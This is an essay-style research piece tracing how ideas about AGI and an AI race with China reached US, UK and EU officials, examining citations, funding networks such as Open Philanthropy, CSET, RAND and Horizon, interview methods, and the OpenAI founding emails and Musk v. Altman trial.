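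Some people in the safety community blamed themselves. A commenter in the forum thread *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* wrote that "we contributed to this", because many important people had read Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay on AGI. This is possible, since the essay appeared in June 2024 and the commission's report is current to 11 October. The chapter's notes on chips, computing power and models never cite Aschenbrenner. But the commissioners gave no notes for any recommendation, so the lack of a citation is about as likely whether or not they had read him.

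The hearings provide other leads. The chapter draws on a February 2024 session, co-chaired by Helberg, at which a witness from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) testified. According to CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, her testimony covered Chinese investment, institutions and AI governance. The staff also cited a 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, at a summit held by SCSP, the think tank that used the Manhattan Project as a precedent for AGI in a May 2024 paper. The staff evidently knew of SCSP's events, but it is unknown whether they read that paper.

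Congress did not act quickly on the report. In February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating it, and Axios reported that lawmakers were focused mainly on budget legislation. The defense act signed that December required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study AGI, which fell far short of a crash program to build it.

### Documents that name their sources

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) made a similar proposal in January 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, its six-page memo, calls for several "moonshot" programs modeled on efforts like the Manhattan Project. The memo has 26 footnotes, most of them linked. A web version is titled *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*.

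The notes in SCSP's strategy document let readers judge how well its sources support its claims. For the claim that the next level of AGI was expected in 2025, the document cites a blog post by Sam Altman of OpenAI and a magazine article by Ylli Bajraktari. It does not mention that Bajraktari runs SCSP. The forecast therefore relies on the head of a company that sells AI and the head of the organization making the forecast.

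According to the memo about beating China, "virtuoso levels of AGI" had not yet arrived. "Virtuoso" is a grade on a scale from a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, which is cited in the memo's first footnote. One of the paper's authors, Allan Dafoe, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, a safety-community institute that began in Oxford. The citation thus links the memo directly to the safety community, but the borrowed idea is a scale for measuring progress.

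Unlike the commission's chapter, the memo names two Beijing institutes that openly aim to build AGI and links to their websites. Those pages are reasonable evidence that Chinese researchers want AGI, but weaker evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build it. The memo's next sentence attributes the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 to statements by President Xi. Its footnote links instead to the 2017 plan, which the State Council issued, a mismatch that readers will notice only if they open the link.

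One link in the memo, to an article about data centers, carries a tracking tag from ChatGPT. Someone at SCSP apparently found the article by asking a chatbot, a step that footnotes do not normally record. The memo does not cite a source much closer to its subject, although SCSP very probably knew about it: the commission's own proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI, which had made headlines two months earlier.

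Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, credited a source more directly. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he favored an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips from its rivals. He explained in a footnote that the phrase was the title of a forthcoming RAND paper on roughly the same strategy. Amodei had evidently learned of the paper before it was public, so a database search at the time would have missed the connection. The footnote is excellent evidence of where the name came from, but weaker evidence that RAND changed his mind, because he may already have wanted democracies to have an advantage and only adopted the name.

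### Asking for the missing footnote

Speeches rarely have footnotes, but in some places the public can request the records behind them. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that AI was expected to approach human reasoning as early as the following year, rather than around 2050 as previously expected. When asked for the documents behind this claim, the European Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge, a review of scientific literature, and statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia.

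The reply shows what the text of the speech does not, that a timeline often associated with safety researchers reached the head of the EU's executive at least partly through people selling AI systems and chips. Amodei is both a safety advocate and a businessman, so a researcher would have to decide how to classify him, and the count would depend on that choice.

But officials write such replies after the speech, and may look for respectable sources to support a line that a speechwriter picked up elsewhere. Drafts and emails from before the speech would be better evidence. In the American case, the most useful records would be each draft of the recommendation and any note in which Kuiken first proposed the AGI project.

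Dated drafts would also help with two errors that citation tracing is prone to. Officials leave out conversations, secret briefings and articles they half remember, so a count of footnotes can miss the most important influences. They also add citations to defend choices they have already made, and the count then credits authors who had no influence on those choices. If a proposal was in the first draft but its sources appeared only in the third, officials probably found those sources afterward to support it. A source in the first draft may have prompted the proposal, but the drafter may also have looked for it after reaching the conclusion.

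## How ideas reached officials through think tanks, funders and staff

A researcher can draw a channel map to trace the conversations, job offers and emailed drafts that are never cited. The map is a dated chart of the people, organizations, grants, jobs, briefings and publications that could have carried an idea from its authors to officials.

### Building a channel map

The researcher starts from a decision, establishes its date and lists the officials who worked on it, then traces their careers through staff biographies, grant databases, hearing transcripts and records released under freedom of information laws. Every link needs a date, a description and a supporting document. Two people who worked at the same institute count as linked only if their time there overlapped or one of them hired the other. A grant links a funder to an organization, but linking the funder to a particular employee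 requires further evidence.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to reconstruct how Ben Buchanan became an AI adviser in the Biden White House. Jason Matheny, founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He hired Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow staff from universities and nonprofits.

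Georgetown paid Buchanan's White House salary and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the salary can't be attributed to Open Philanthropy just because the foundation provided almost all of CSET's funding. The Hewlett Foundation also funded CyberAI, Buchanan's project at CSET. Hewlett's *Georgetown University* grant page lists $2 million for the project in November 2019, and a later Hewlett entry adds $3 million in March 2022.

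The researcher then checks the order of events, because contact cannot explain a position the official had already taken. The map must therefore include dated statements of the official's views from before and after the contact.

### Expert networks as a theory of influence

Political scientists have a theory of how such networks work. In his *Introduction* to a journal issue on international cooperation, Peter Haas (1992) described "epistemic communities" as networks of professionals with recognized expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Their members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

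Haas argues that officials facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their own country's interests are, so they ask specialists to explain the problem's causes and the likely effects of each response. The specialists' influence lasts if they or their allies then take posts in agencies and advisory bodies. The journal issue's case studies included nuclear arms control and ozone layer protection.

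The safety community only partly fits this description. Its members broadly share a wish to prevent catastrophe, but they disagree on the causal belief that matters most here, that an American lead over China makes catastrophe less likely. Other experts dispute the community's authority. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, dismissed its warnings as "speculative science fiction" in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

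Haas set a demanding standard for showing that an epistemic community influenced policy. Researchers have to identify its members and their beliefs, follow their activities, show their influence on officials at particular times, and name credible alternatives that officials would otherwise have chosen. Haas also wanted comparisons between countries with and without an active community, and between periods before, during and after its activity. Later work often fell short of this standard. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most of it focused narrowly on groups of scientists. Studies that pick networks already known for their success can't show how often similar networks fail.

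### The American route

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of doing good. In January 2019 the foundation gave $55 million to launch CSET. The grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists Buchanan and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, among the founding team.

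Before that grant, Matheny had directed the intelligence community's research agency and researched existential risk at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He was also serving on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. In 2021 the commission warned that without action the United States would probably "lose its leadership position in AI to China in the next decade", as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*.

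The table lists the main links, with dates. "Horizon" refers to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology fellows in government offices and think tanks.

| Date | Link | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy to CSET | $55 million |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy to CSET | $8 million |
| March 2021 | Matheny joins the White House and later hires Buchanan | |
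| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy to CSET | $38.9 million |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy to the first Horizon fellowships | $2.9 million |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy to RAND, by then under Matheny | $5.5 million |
| September 2023 | Matheny becomes a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | |
| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy to RAND | $10.5 million |
| 2023 | Good Ventures, also run by Moskovitz and Tuna, to Horizon | $11.8 million |

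Press figures don't always match the grant records. The three awards to CSET, including the one in Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, add up to $101.9 million, but journalists have reported $97 million. Politico reported a biosecurity gift to RAND as $10 million, but Open Philanthropy lists it as $14 million.

Tarun Chhabra's influences are harder to trace. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced key work on the 2022 chip export controls to several people who overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, and it names Chhabra alongside Matheny and Buchanan. He had also worked on China's growing global role as a fellow at the Brookings Institution, so CSET was not his only possible source of ideas about rivalry with China.

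RAND is much larger than CSET. Open Philanthropy left its April 2023 gift to Matheny's discretion, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes the October gift the same way. Open Philanthropy lists another $7.5 million in 2024. Its later gift to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center was $6 million, and a Good Ventures entry for May 2025 adds $2.5 million. With the biosecurity money, these gifts total $46 million over several years. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports $469.7 million in revenue for fiscal 2025 alone, about 71% of it from federal agencies. Open Philanthropy's money is therefore a small part of RAND's budget, but it could be a large part of what RAND spends on advanced AI.

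By October 2023, Horizon had fellows working for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three lawmakers closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, along with others in the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House. Many stayed on in permanent jobs.

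The network is still growing. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), founded at Yale in 2016 and later based in Oxford, announced a permanent Washington office in November 2026. It plans to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens, and says that alumni of its programs already work in Washington think tanks (GovAI, 2026).

### What traveled along it

The strongest evidence of influence through this route concerns President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies building the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. In a 2024 Senate Commerce Committee letter, Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, cited Politico's finding that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate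 panel on 19 September 2023.

Although Cruz was attacking RAND, and accused it in the same letter of helping to censor Americans, the claim about the six recommendations can be checked against two public texts. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because if RAND staff were already helping with the order in September, Alstott may have been describing provisions he knew the White House was considering. The drafts would be better evidence, especially with dates and the White House's edits. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

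There is also good evidence that these ideas reached Congress. In an April 2023 email, which RAND confirmed, Alstott wrote that he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. After Alstott and others testified that September, Senator Mitt Romney said their testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The word "underscored" suggests that he was already worried.

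Licensing and safety reports restrain AI companies, but the hypothesis needs evidence that the network also spread a reason to race. Open Philanthropy's explanation of the CSET grant is evidence against this. Its staff wrote that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much more dangerous. They also acknowledged something close to an attention hazard, in that CSET might do harm by drawing attention to AI and security, but the harm they described was premature regulation. They did not list encouraging a race among the ways the grant could go wrong.

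A funder's intentions don't determine what its grantees tell officials. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had spent his whole career trying to keep America ahead of China in AI while making the technology safe. Matheny told a RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls". He said this a year after the original chip controls, and as head of the think tank he had reason to describe its work to staff as influential.

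Jacobin's critical article *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* goes much further, calling longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, "key players" in the 2022 controls. The careers shown on the map make that claim plausible but do not prove it.

### How the funders and institutes answer

Critics have accused this network of steering policy toward speculative dangers and of serving AI companies in which its donors had a stake. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the Horizon placements "a conflict of interest".

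Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, called the idea of a financial motive "misguided" and told Politico that many of the group's AI policy grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. He said the OpenAI grant supported safety work and came with no equity. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic stake back into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

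RAND said it has strict rules against funders influencing its analysis, and CSET said it has "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Both were answering the charge that donors dictate conclusions, but donors can also have influence by choosing whom to fund, which independence rules do little to prevent. Open Philanthropy supported CSET largely because of Matheny, and its staff wrote that they would reconsider if he left.

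Horizon said that it takes no policy positions, that host offices decide what fellows work on, and that it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. An Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 complicates the last point. It said the program would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Several Senate offices with fellows replied that the senators made their own decisions.

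### Britain in 2023

In Britain, AI safety ideas reached officials by a shorter and more public route. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Two months earlier, Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging companies to slow the race to what he called "God-like AI".

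The body became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Its advisers included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had written about catastrophic risk from AI. They also included the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. Politico wrote that researchers tied to effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. That overstates the case, at least for the taskforce, which tested models and advised ministers but had no power to regulate companies.

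On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had worked during the war. The European Union and more than two dozen countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that month. Safety researchers had unusually direct access to the government, which responded with testing and with diplomacy that included China.

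Britain is a useful but imperfect comparison of the sort Haas recommended. If the AI safety community's ideas were enough to make a government race, the British government should have raced. It did want a strong AI industry, but it had stated that aim in its 2021 strategy, before the taskforce existed. It had also promised in that strategy to take AGI risk seriously, so the taskforce cannot have introduced ministers to the idea.

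### Companies and venture investors

A separate route runs from technology companies and venture capital to the Trump administration. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, was a general partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. David Sacks, who served as the president's AI czar, had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Vice President JD Vance worked at an investment firm founded by Peter Thiel, who later gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign.

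Michael Kratsios, another senior technology official, had been the government's chief technology officer during Trump's first term and then a managing director at Scale AI, which sells data and AI services to the Pentagon. He already had his own ideas when Scale hired him, so a map that began with his job there would make it look as though ideas had moved only from the company into government.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, together about 2.5% of the $239 million it raised. Such donations are easy to find and may secure access, but they are poor evidence that anyone changed their mind about AI.

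The message on this route also differs from the safety community's. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, the California safety bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm was using rivalry with China as an argument against regulation, one that doesn't depend on AGI being near. Transformer found that technology executives had made similar arguments years earlier. In 2018, several months before CSET opened, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

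Safety groups have since spent heavily on elections, which complicates the picture of rich companies facing poorer safety groups. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, to a network of political committees that opposes state AI laws. Yet of the $72.3 million that AI-focused committees had spent on the 2026 midterms by 6 November, $44.4 million came from safety and populist groups. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the industry network's main committee had raised nothing in the previous quarter. This money came too late to explain earlier policies, but it could shape the next Congress.

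Some people and institutions belong on both routes, which makes donors as hard to sort as cited authors. Schmidt chaired the national security commission and then the think tank SCSP, and he has invested heavily in AI companies. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) cites a Politico finding that his philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid a White House science office employee who later became the office's chief of staff. Safety funding also depends on the industry. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), the next large wave of it depends on two AI companies listing on the stock market.

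### Testing the map

Extensive contacts between officials and the AI safety community are not enough to show influence, because people in Washington who work on the same subject tend to know each other. Officials in this network have to be compared with those outside it. Belief in an AI rivalry with China was common outside the network. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the military on AI. Matheny was one of 15 members of the national security commission, and most of the others came from technology companies, universities or government and had no known tie to the safety community.

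The test should therefore focus on narrower beliefs, such as that AGI is close or that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8 of 10 officials linked to the network and 7 of 10 unlinked officials favored competing with China, while 6 of the linked officials and 1 of the unlinked officials expected AGI within five years. The difference in AGI expectations would be a good reason to investigate the network further, but the difference on China would be almost no evidence about it. Nobody has published such a count, although comparing congressional offices with and without fellows could provide part of the data.

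People with these links also disagree with each other. In 2023 Matheny and Alstott urged Congress to license advanced AI, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Some Horizon fellows worked in support of export controls, and others have published essays criticizing apocalyptic arguments about AI. Knowing only that someone had been a Horizon fellow, a researcher could guess that the person cared about AI policy but could not reliably guess which policy they favored.

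It is harder to tell whether people acquired their views from the network or joined it because they already held them. Haas raised the same question about officials who cooperate across governments, asking whether their interests come from their jobs or predate them. Matheny's work in Oxford came before Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET, and Hogarth's essay came before his appointment. Buchanan's statement about his "entire career" would put him in the same group, but he made it in 2026, and earlier writing would be better evidence. His 2017 book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, is an obvious place to start because it predates CSET by two years.

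The network can still change policy even if it mostly selects people who already agree with it. A foundation that never persuades anyone could have a large effect by helping a person with unusual views get a job that would otherwise have gone to someone else. Estimating that effect for Buchanan would require knowing whom Matheny would have hired instead and what that person thought about AI and China, which the hiring records released so far do not show.

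## What officials and executives say about where their AGI views came from

After mapping who knew whom, a researcher can ask officials and executives where their ideas about AGI came from. They often have an answer, but they have reputations to protect, and even candid people are often wrong about what changed their minds.

### Why people misreport their influences

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people have little access to the causes of their own judgments. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Although the pairs were identical, 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had affected them when the researchers suggested it.

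They also discuss an older experiment that is closer to the problem of tracing ideas. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. The solution was to set one swinging. When people got stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord so that it swung, and they typically solved the problem within a minute. Fewer than a third credited the hint. Before the real hint, Maier had shown some people a useless one, a weight twirling on a cord, and they credited that instead. An official who got an idea from a colleague's remark could just as sincerely credit a famous book.

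Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people don't know what caused their judgment, they offer a plausible theory of what usually causes such a judgment. This is a particular risk here, because the story that Silicon Valley read Bostrom and became afraid of AI is so familiar that an executive could repeat it without remembering anything. But people do know a good deal about their own lives, including whom they met, what they read and what they planned to do, so an interviewer should start by asking about those things.

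### Designing the interviews

In *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing* (2007), Oisín Tansey argued that researchers reconstructing a decision should list everyone whose position gave them a part in it, then ask each of them who else mattered. He advised against sampling officials at random, because that might miss the one person who wrote the proposal.

Referrals tend to stay within one circle of friends, so the researcher needs several starting points, such as the White House, the Pentagon and the companies that the decision affected. The researcher must also interview people who heard the idea and rejected it. If 30 officials attended the same briefing on AGI and the researcher interviews only the five who were convinced, the briefing will seem more persuasive than it was.

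The order of the questions matters because once people have offered a cause, they may fit their memories to it. A model sequence would be:

1. What were you working on in the year before the decision, and with whom?
2. When did you first discuss AGI at work? Is there a calendar entry, email or draft from that time?
3. What had you read or heard about it by then, and who gave it to you?
4. What did you recommend before that date, and what did you recommend afterwards?
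5. Who disagreed with you, and what did they say?
6. What other options did you consider, and why did you drop them?
7. What do you think changed your mind, if anything did?
8. What would you have recommended if you had never come across that argument?

The interviewer should mention Bostrom, "AI 2027" or any other suspected source only after question 3, so that the interviewee can name it unprompted. The answers to the last two questions are opinions, which the researcher then compares with the dates and documents from the earlier answers. Matching accounts from two people are independent evidence only if the two have not been retelling the story to each other for years.

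The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence, starting with the most reliable.

| Evidence | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private records of the time | The writer did not yet know how things would turn out | The writer may have been selling or negotiating |
| Sworn testimony | Lying is a crime, and an opponent asks questions | Witnesses speak years later and have a stake in the result |
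| Later interviews | The interviewer can ask for dates and documents | Memories fade, and exaggeration costs little |
| Public credit given to others | It may point to a source nobody had considered | It may be flattery, blame or a joke |

This order is only a starting point. An interview that leads to a dated draft is better evidence than testimony about what someone felt ten years earlier.

### Three American officials

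Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described his sources when he presented the administration's memorandum on AI at the National Defense University in October 2024. Over four years he had met scientists, entrepreneurs, heads of AI labs and civil society advocates, who disagreed about what would come next. Some expected AI capabilities to grow exponentially, "building on themselves", possibly well within the decade, while others expected a plateau. Sullivan backed neither group and said the government had to prepare for the whole range of outcomes.

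Sullivan had clearly heard something close to the intelligence explosion idea, but his argument for competing with China did not depend on it. He warned that the United States could have the best AI models and still lose because its rivals put theirs to use faster, which is an argument about adopting existing technology. He had reason to emphasize adoption because he was addressing military officers whom he wanted to adopt AI. He identified the people he had consulted only by occupation, and a researcher would need names and dates to trace his views to them.

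Ben Buchanan, the White House AI adviser who had come from CSET, was more guarded. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a public interview that December, Gregory Allen asked whether he had foreseen increasingly general AI models when the government was preparing its chip controls in 2022. Buchanan declined to speak for his colleagues, saying he had not discussed it with them. He referred Allen to his own published work as a professor, including a *Foreign Affairs* article about the importance of computing power. Earlier in the interview, he had described general-purpose systems "without getting into the AGI discussion".

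This answer is more useful than a recollection because anyone can check a dated publication. The *Foreign Affairs* article and a related paper, "The AI Triad", came out in 2020. They show what Buchanan thought before he joined the government, but he was already at CSET by then. Allen recalled meeting Buchanan at Harvard in about 2016, when Buchanan was writing a paper on machine learning for policymakers, so Buchanan's interest in AI policy predates CSET. Comparing the Harvard paper with those from 2020 would show whether he began thinking about general AI after he moved to CSET.

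When Buchanan spoke to Allen, he was still defending the administration's record and had little to gain from a debate about AGI. He was more forthcoming in March 2025, after leaving office, when he told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that he expected something like AGI within about four years. To explain why the United States should lead, he cited President Kennedy's 1962 moon speech, which argued that American preeminence would help decide whether space became peaceful or a theater of war. Buchanan may have chosen the speech because listeners would know it, but its argument that staying ahead keeps a technology safe is much older than the AI safety community.

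In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Douthat's recent guests. "AI 2027" describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research while the United States and China race. One of its two endings leads to human extinction. Vance said he worried about such things. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it were getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

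Vance's remark is good evidence that he read "AI 2027", although such a claim is easy to make. It is weak evidence that he accepted the paper's ideas, since he did not say that he found its dates or its account of self-improving AI convincing. He had also taken his position on competition before "AI 2027" was published in April 2025. At a summit in Paris that February, he said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". An interviewer could ask him who gave him the paper and whether he recommended anything different after reading it.

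### The emails about starting OpenAI

Much better records exist for OpenAI because litigation made many of its founders' private messages public. Elon Musk, who co-founded the company in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued it and Sam Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in April 2026.

Musk and Altman had both encountered the safety community's arguments before they planned OpenAI. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post days later, he called for regulation to slow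 down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys", because so much would depend on the first superhuman system. He thanked Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, for reading drafts.

According to *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of the released messages, Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

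Altman's email to Musk matches the hypothesis more closely than any other document in this history. Altman had read Bostrom and had publicly called the technology a threat to human existence, and he privately proposed to build it before a rival did. But he was also asking for help from Musk, a billionaire whose fear of AI was well known, so he had reason to present the project as a response to that fear. His blog posts make it less likely that he invented the worry for this email, though they can't rule out ambition, or a wish to work on the most important technology of the time, as the larger motive.

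Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a private email of November 2015 in which Musk likewise wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". He pledged $1 billion and gave about $38 million, under 4% of the pledge but still enough money to suggest that he believed it. The company's launch statement is weaker evidence, because Musk told Altman while they were drafting it that its whole purpose was to attract talent.

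On 2 January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk a post from Slate Star Codex, a blog popular in the safety community, which argued that making AI open could be dangerous. Musk forwarded it to his OpenAI co-founders. Within an hour Ilya Sutskever, who led the company's research, had summarized the post's argument about a "hard takeoff" (Bostrom's fast takeoff). He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

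Even here, the blog post could have had only limited influence, because the founders had already planned to restrict releases when it appeared on 17 December 2015. Altman had proposed a safety board that October as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and in November he wanted bylaws that required the board's consent. At most, the post gave the founders a better argument for the restriction.

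The founders' fear of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, recurs throughout the emails. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they did not want him to become the dictator either. The belief that whoever controls AGI could control everyone else is very close to Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", though they did not use his term. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024) reported that Nando de Freitas, who had worked at DeepMind, called most of what the emails alleged about it "absolute rubbish".

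The founders had been worrying about a race with Google for two years when, in July 2017, Musk sent his colleagues a *New York Times* article about Beijing's plan for AI. He commented that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed, and sketched a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and then to a "government project (when: ??)".

Lawyers and litigants chose which messages to release, and parts of those messages are still blacked out. The wording also differs between copies. In the court exhibit, Sutskever writes that he and Brockman had been considering their final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement", but the version on OpenAI's website reads "even the non-solicit agreement", which changes the meaning. Researchers who rely on the exact wording should check the exhibit.

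### What the trial tested

Musk said under oath, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", meaning someone who favors humans over digital forms of life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He said the insult convinced him that Page, Google's co-founder, was not taking the dangers of AI seriously.

The date of the quarrel is uncertain. Roytburg reports that Musk placed the conversation in 2015, while Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson put it in 2013. The *New York Times* has placed it at a July 2015 party for Musk's birthday. If the *Times* is right, Page insulted Musk after 24 June, the day Musk answered "Agree on all" to Altman's detailed plan for the lab. The insult could then have made Musk keener to fund OpenAI, but it could not have prompted the idea. The two men may also have argued more than once.

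Musk also testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone other than Musk had ever described the meeting that way. Musk had told the podcaster Joe Rogan much the same in 2018, so he probably did not make it up for the trial. But both accounts come from Musk, so neither corroborates the other, and an Obama aide's notes would be far more useful.

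Altman's testimony about control is better supported. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that he told the jury the co-founders believed no single person should control AGI. This helped his defense, and Musk's lawyers spent much of the trial attacking his honesty. But Musk's aide Shivon Zilis recorded the same demand from Brockman and Sutskever, as their one non-negotiable condition, in notes she wrote for Musk in August 2017, years before anyone sued.

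Both sides had a lot at stake in how OpenAI's history was told. Musk wanted as much as $150 billion returned to OpenAI's nonprofit and Altman removed, and his case depended on showing that others had broken a founding promise. He also owned a competitor, xAI. OpenAI wanted to show that he had lost a power struggle and was now trying to damage a rival.

Neither side, however, had much reason to deny that concern about AGI had inspired the company. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) stated that its one mission since December 2015 had been to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. Savitt did not attack Musk's fears about AGI but argued that Musk was at least as interested in profiting from it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is, because the story flattered both sides and the cross-examination Axios described did little to test it.

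On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge agreed, according to Michigan Public (2026). They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The emails remain the best evidence of why the founders acted, regardless of the verdict.

### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

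On 3 February 2023 Altman tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and spent two decades warning about AI, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". As quoted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman added that Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

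The newsletter interpreted Altman's tweet as retaliation for Yudkowsky's public criticism of him two months earlier, though the tweet is literally a confession that a warning caused a race. Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. The blog post *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) notes that this praise could be trolling, and reports that Yudkowsky said he had cried alone at night over OpenAI's creation. Altman had a further motive for crediting Yudkowsky, because the people running the race would seem less responsible if the field's best-known critic had started it.

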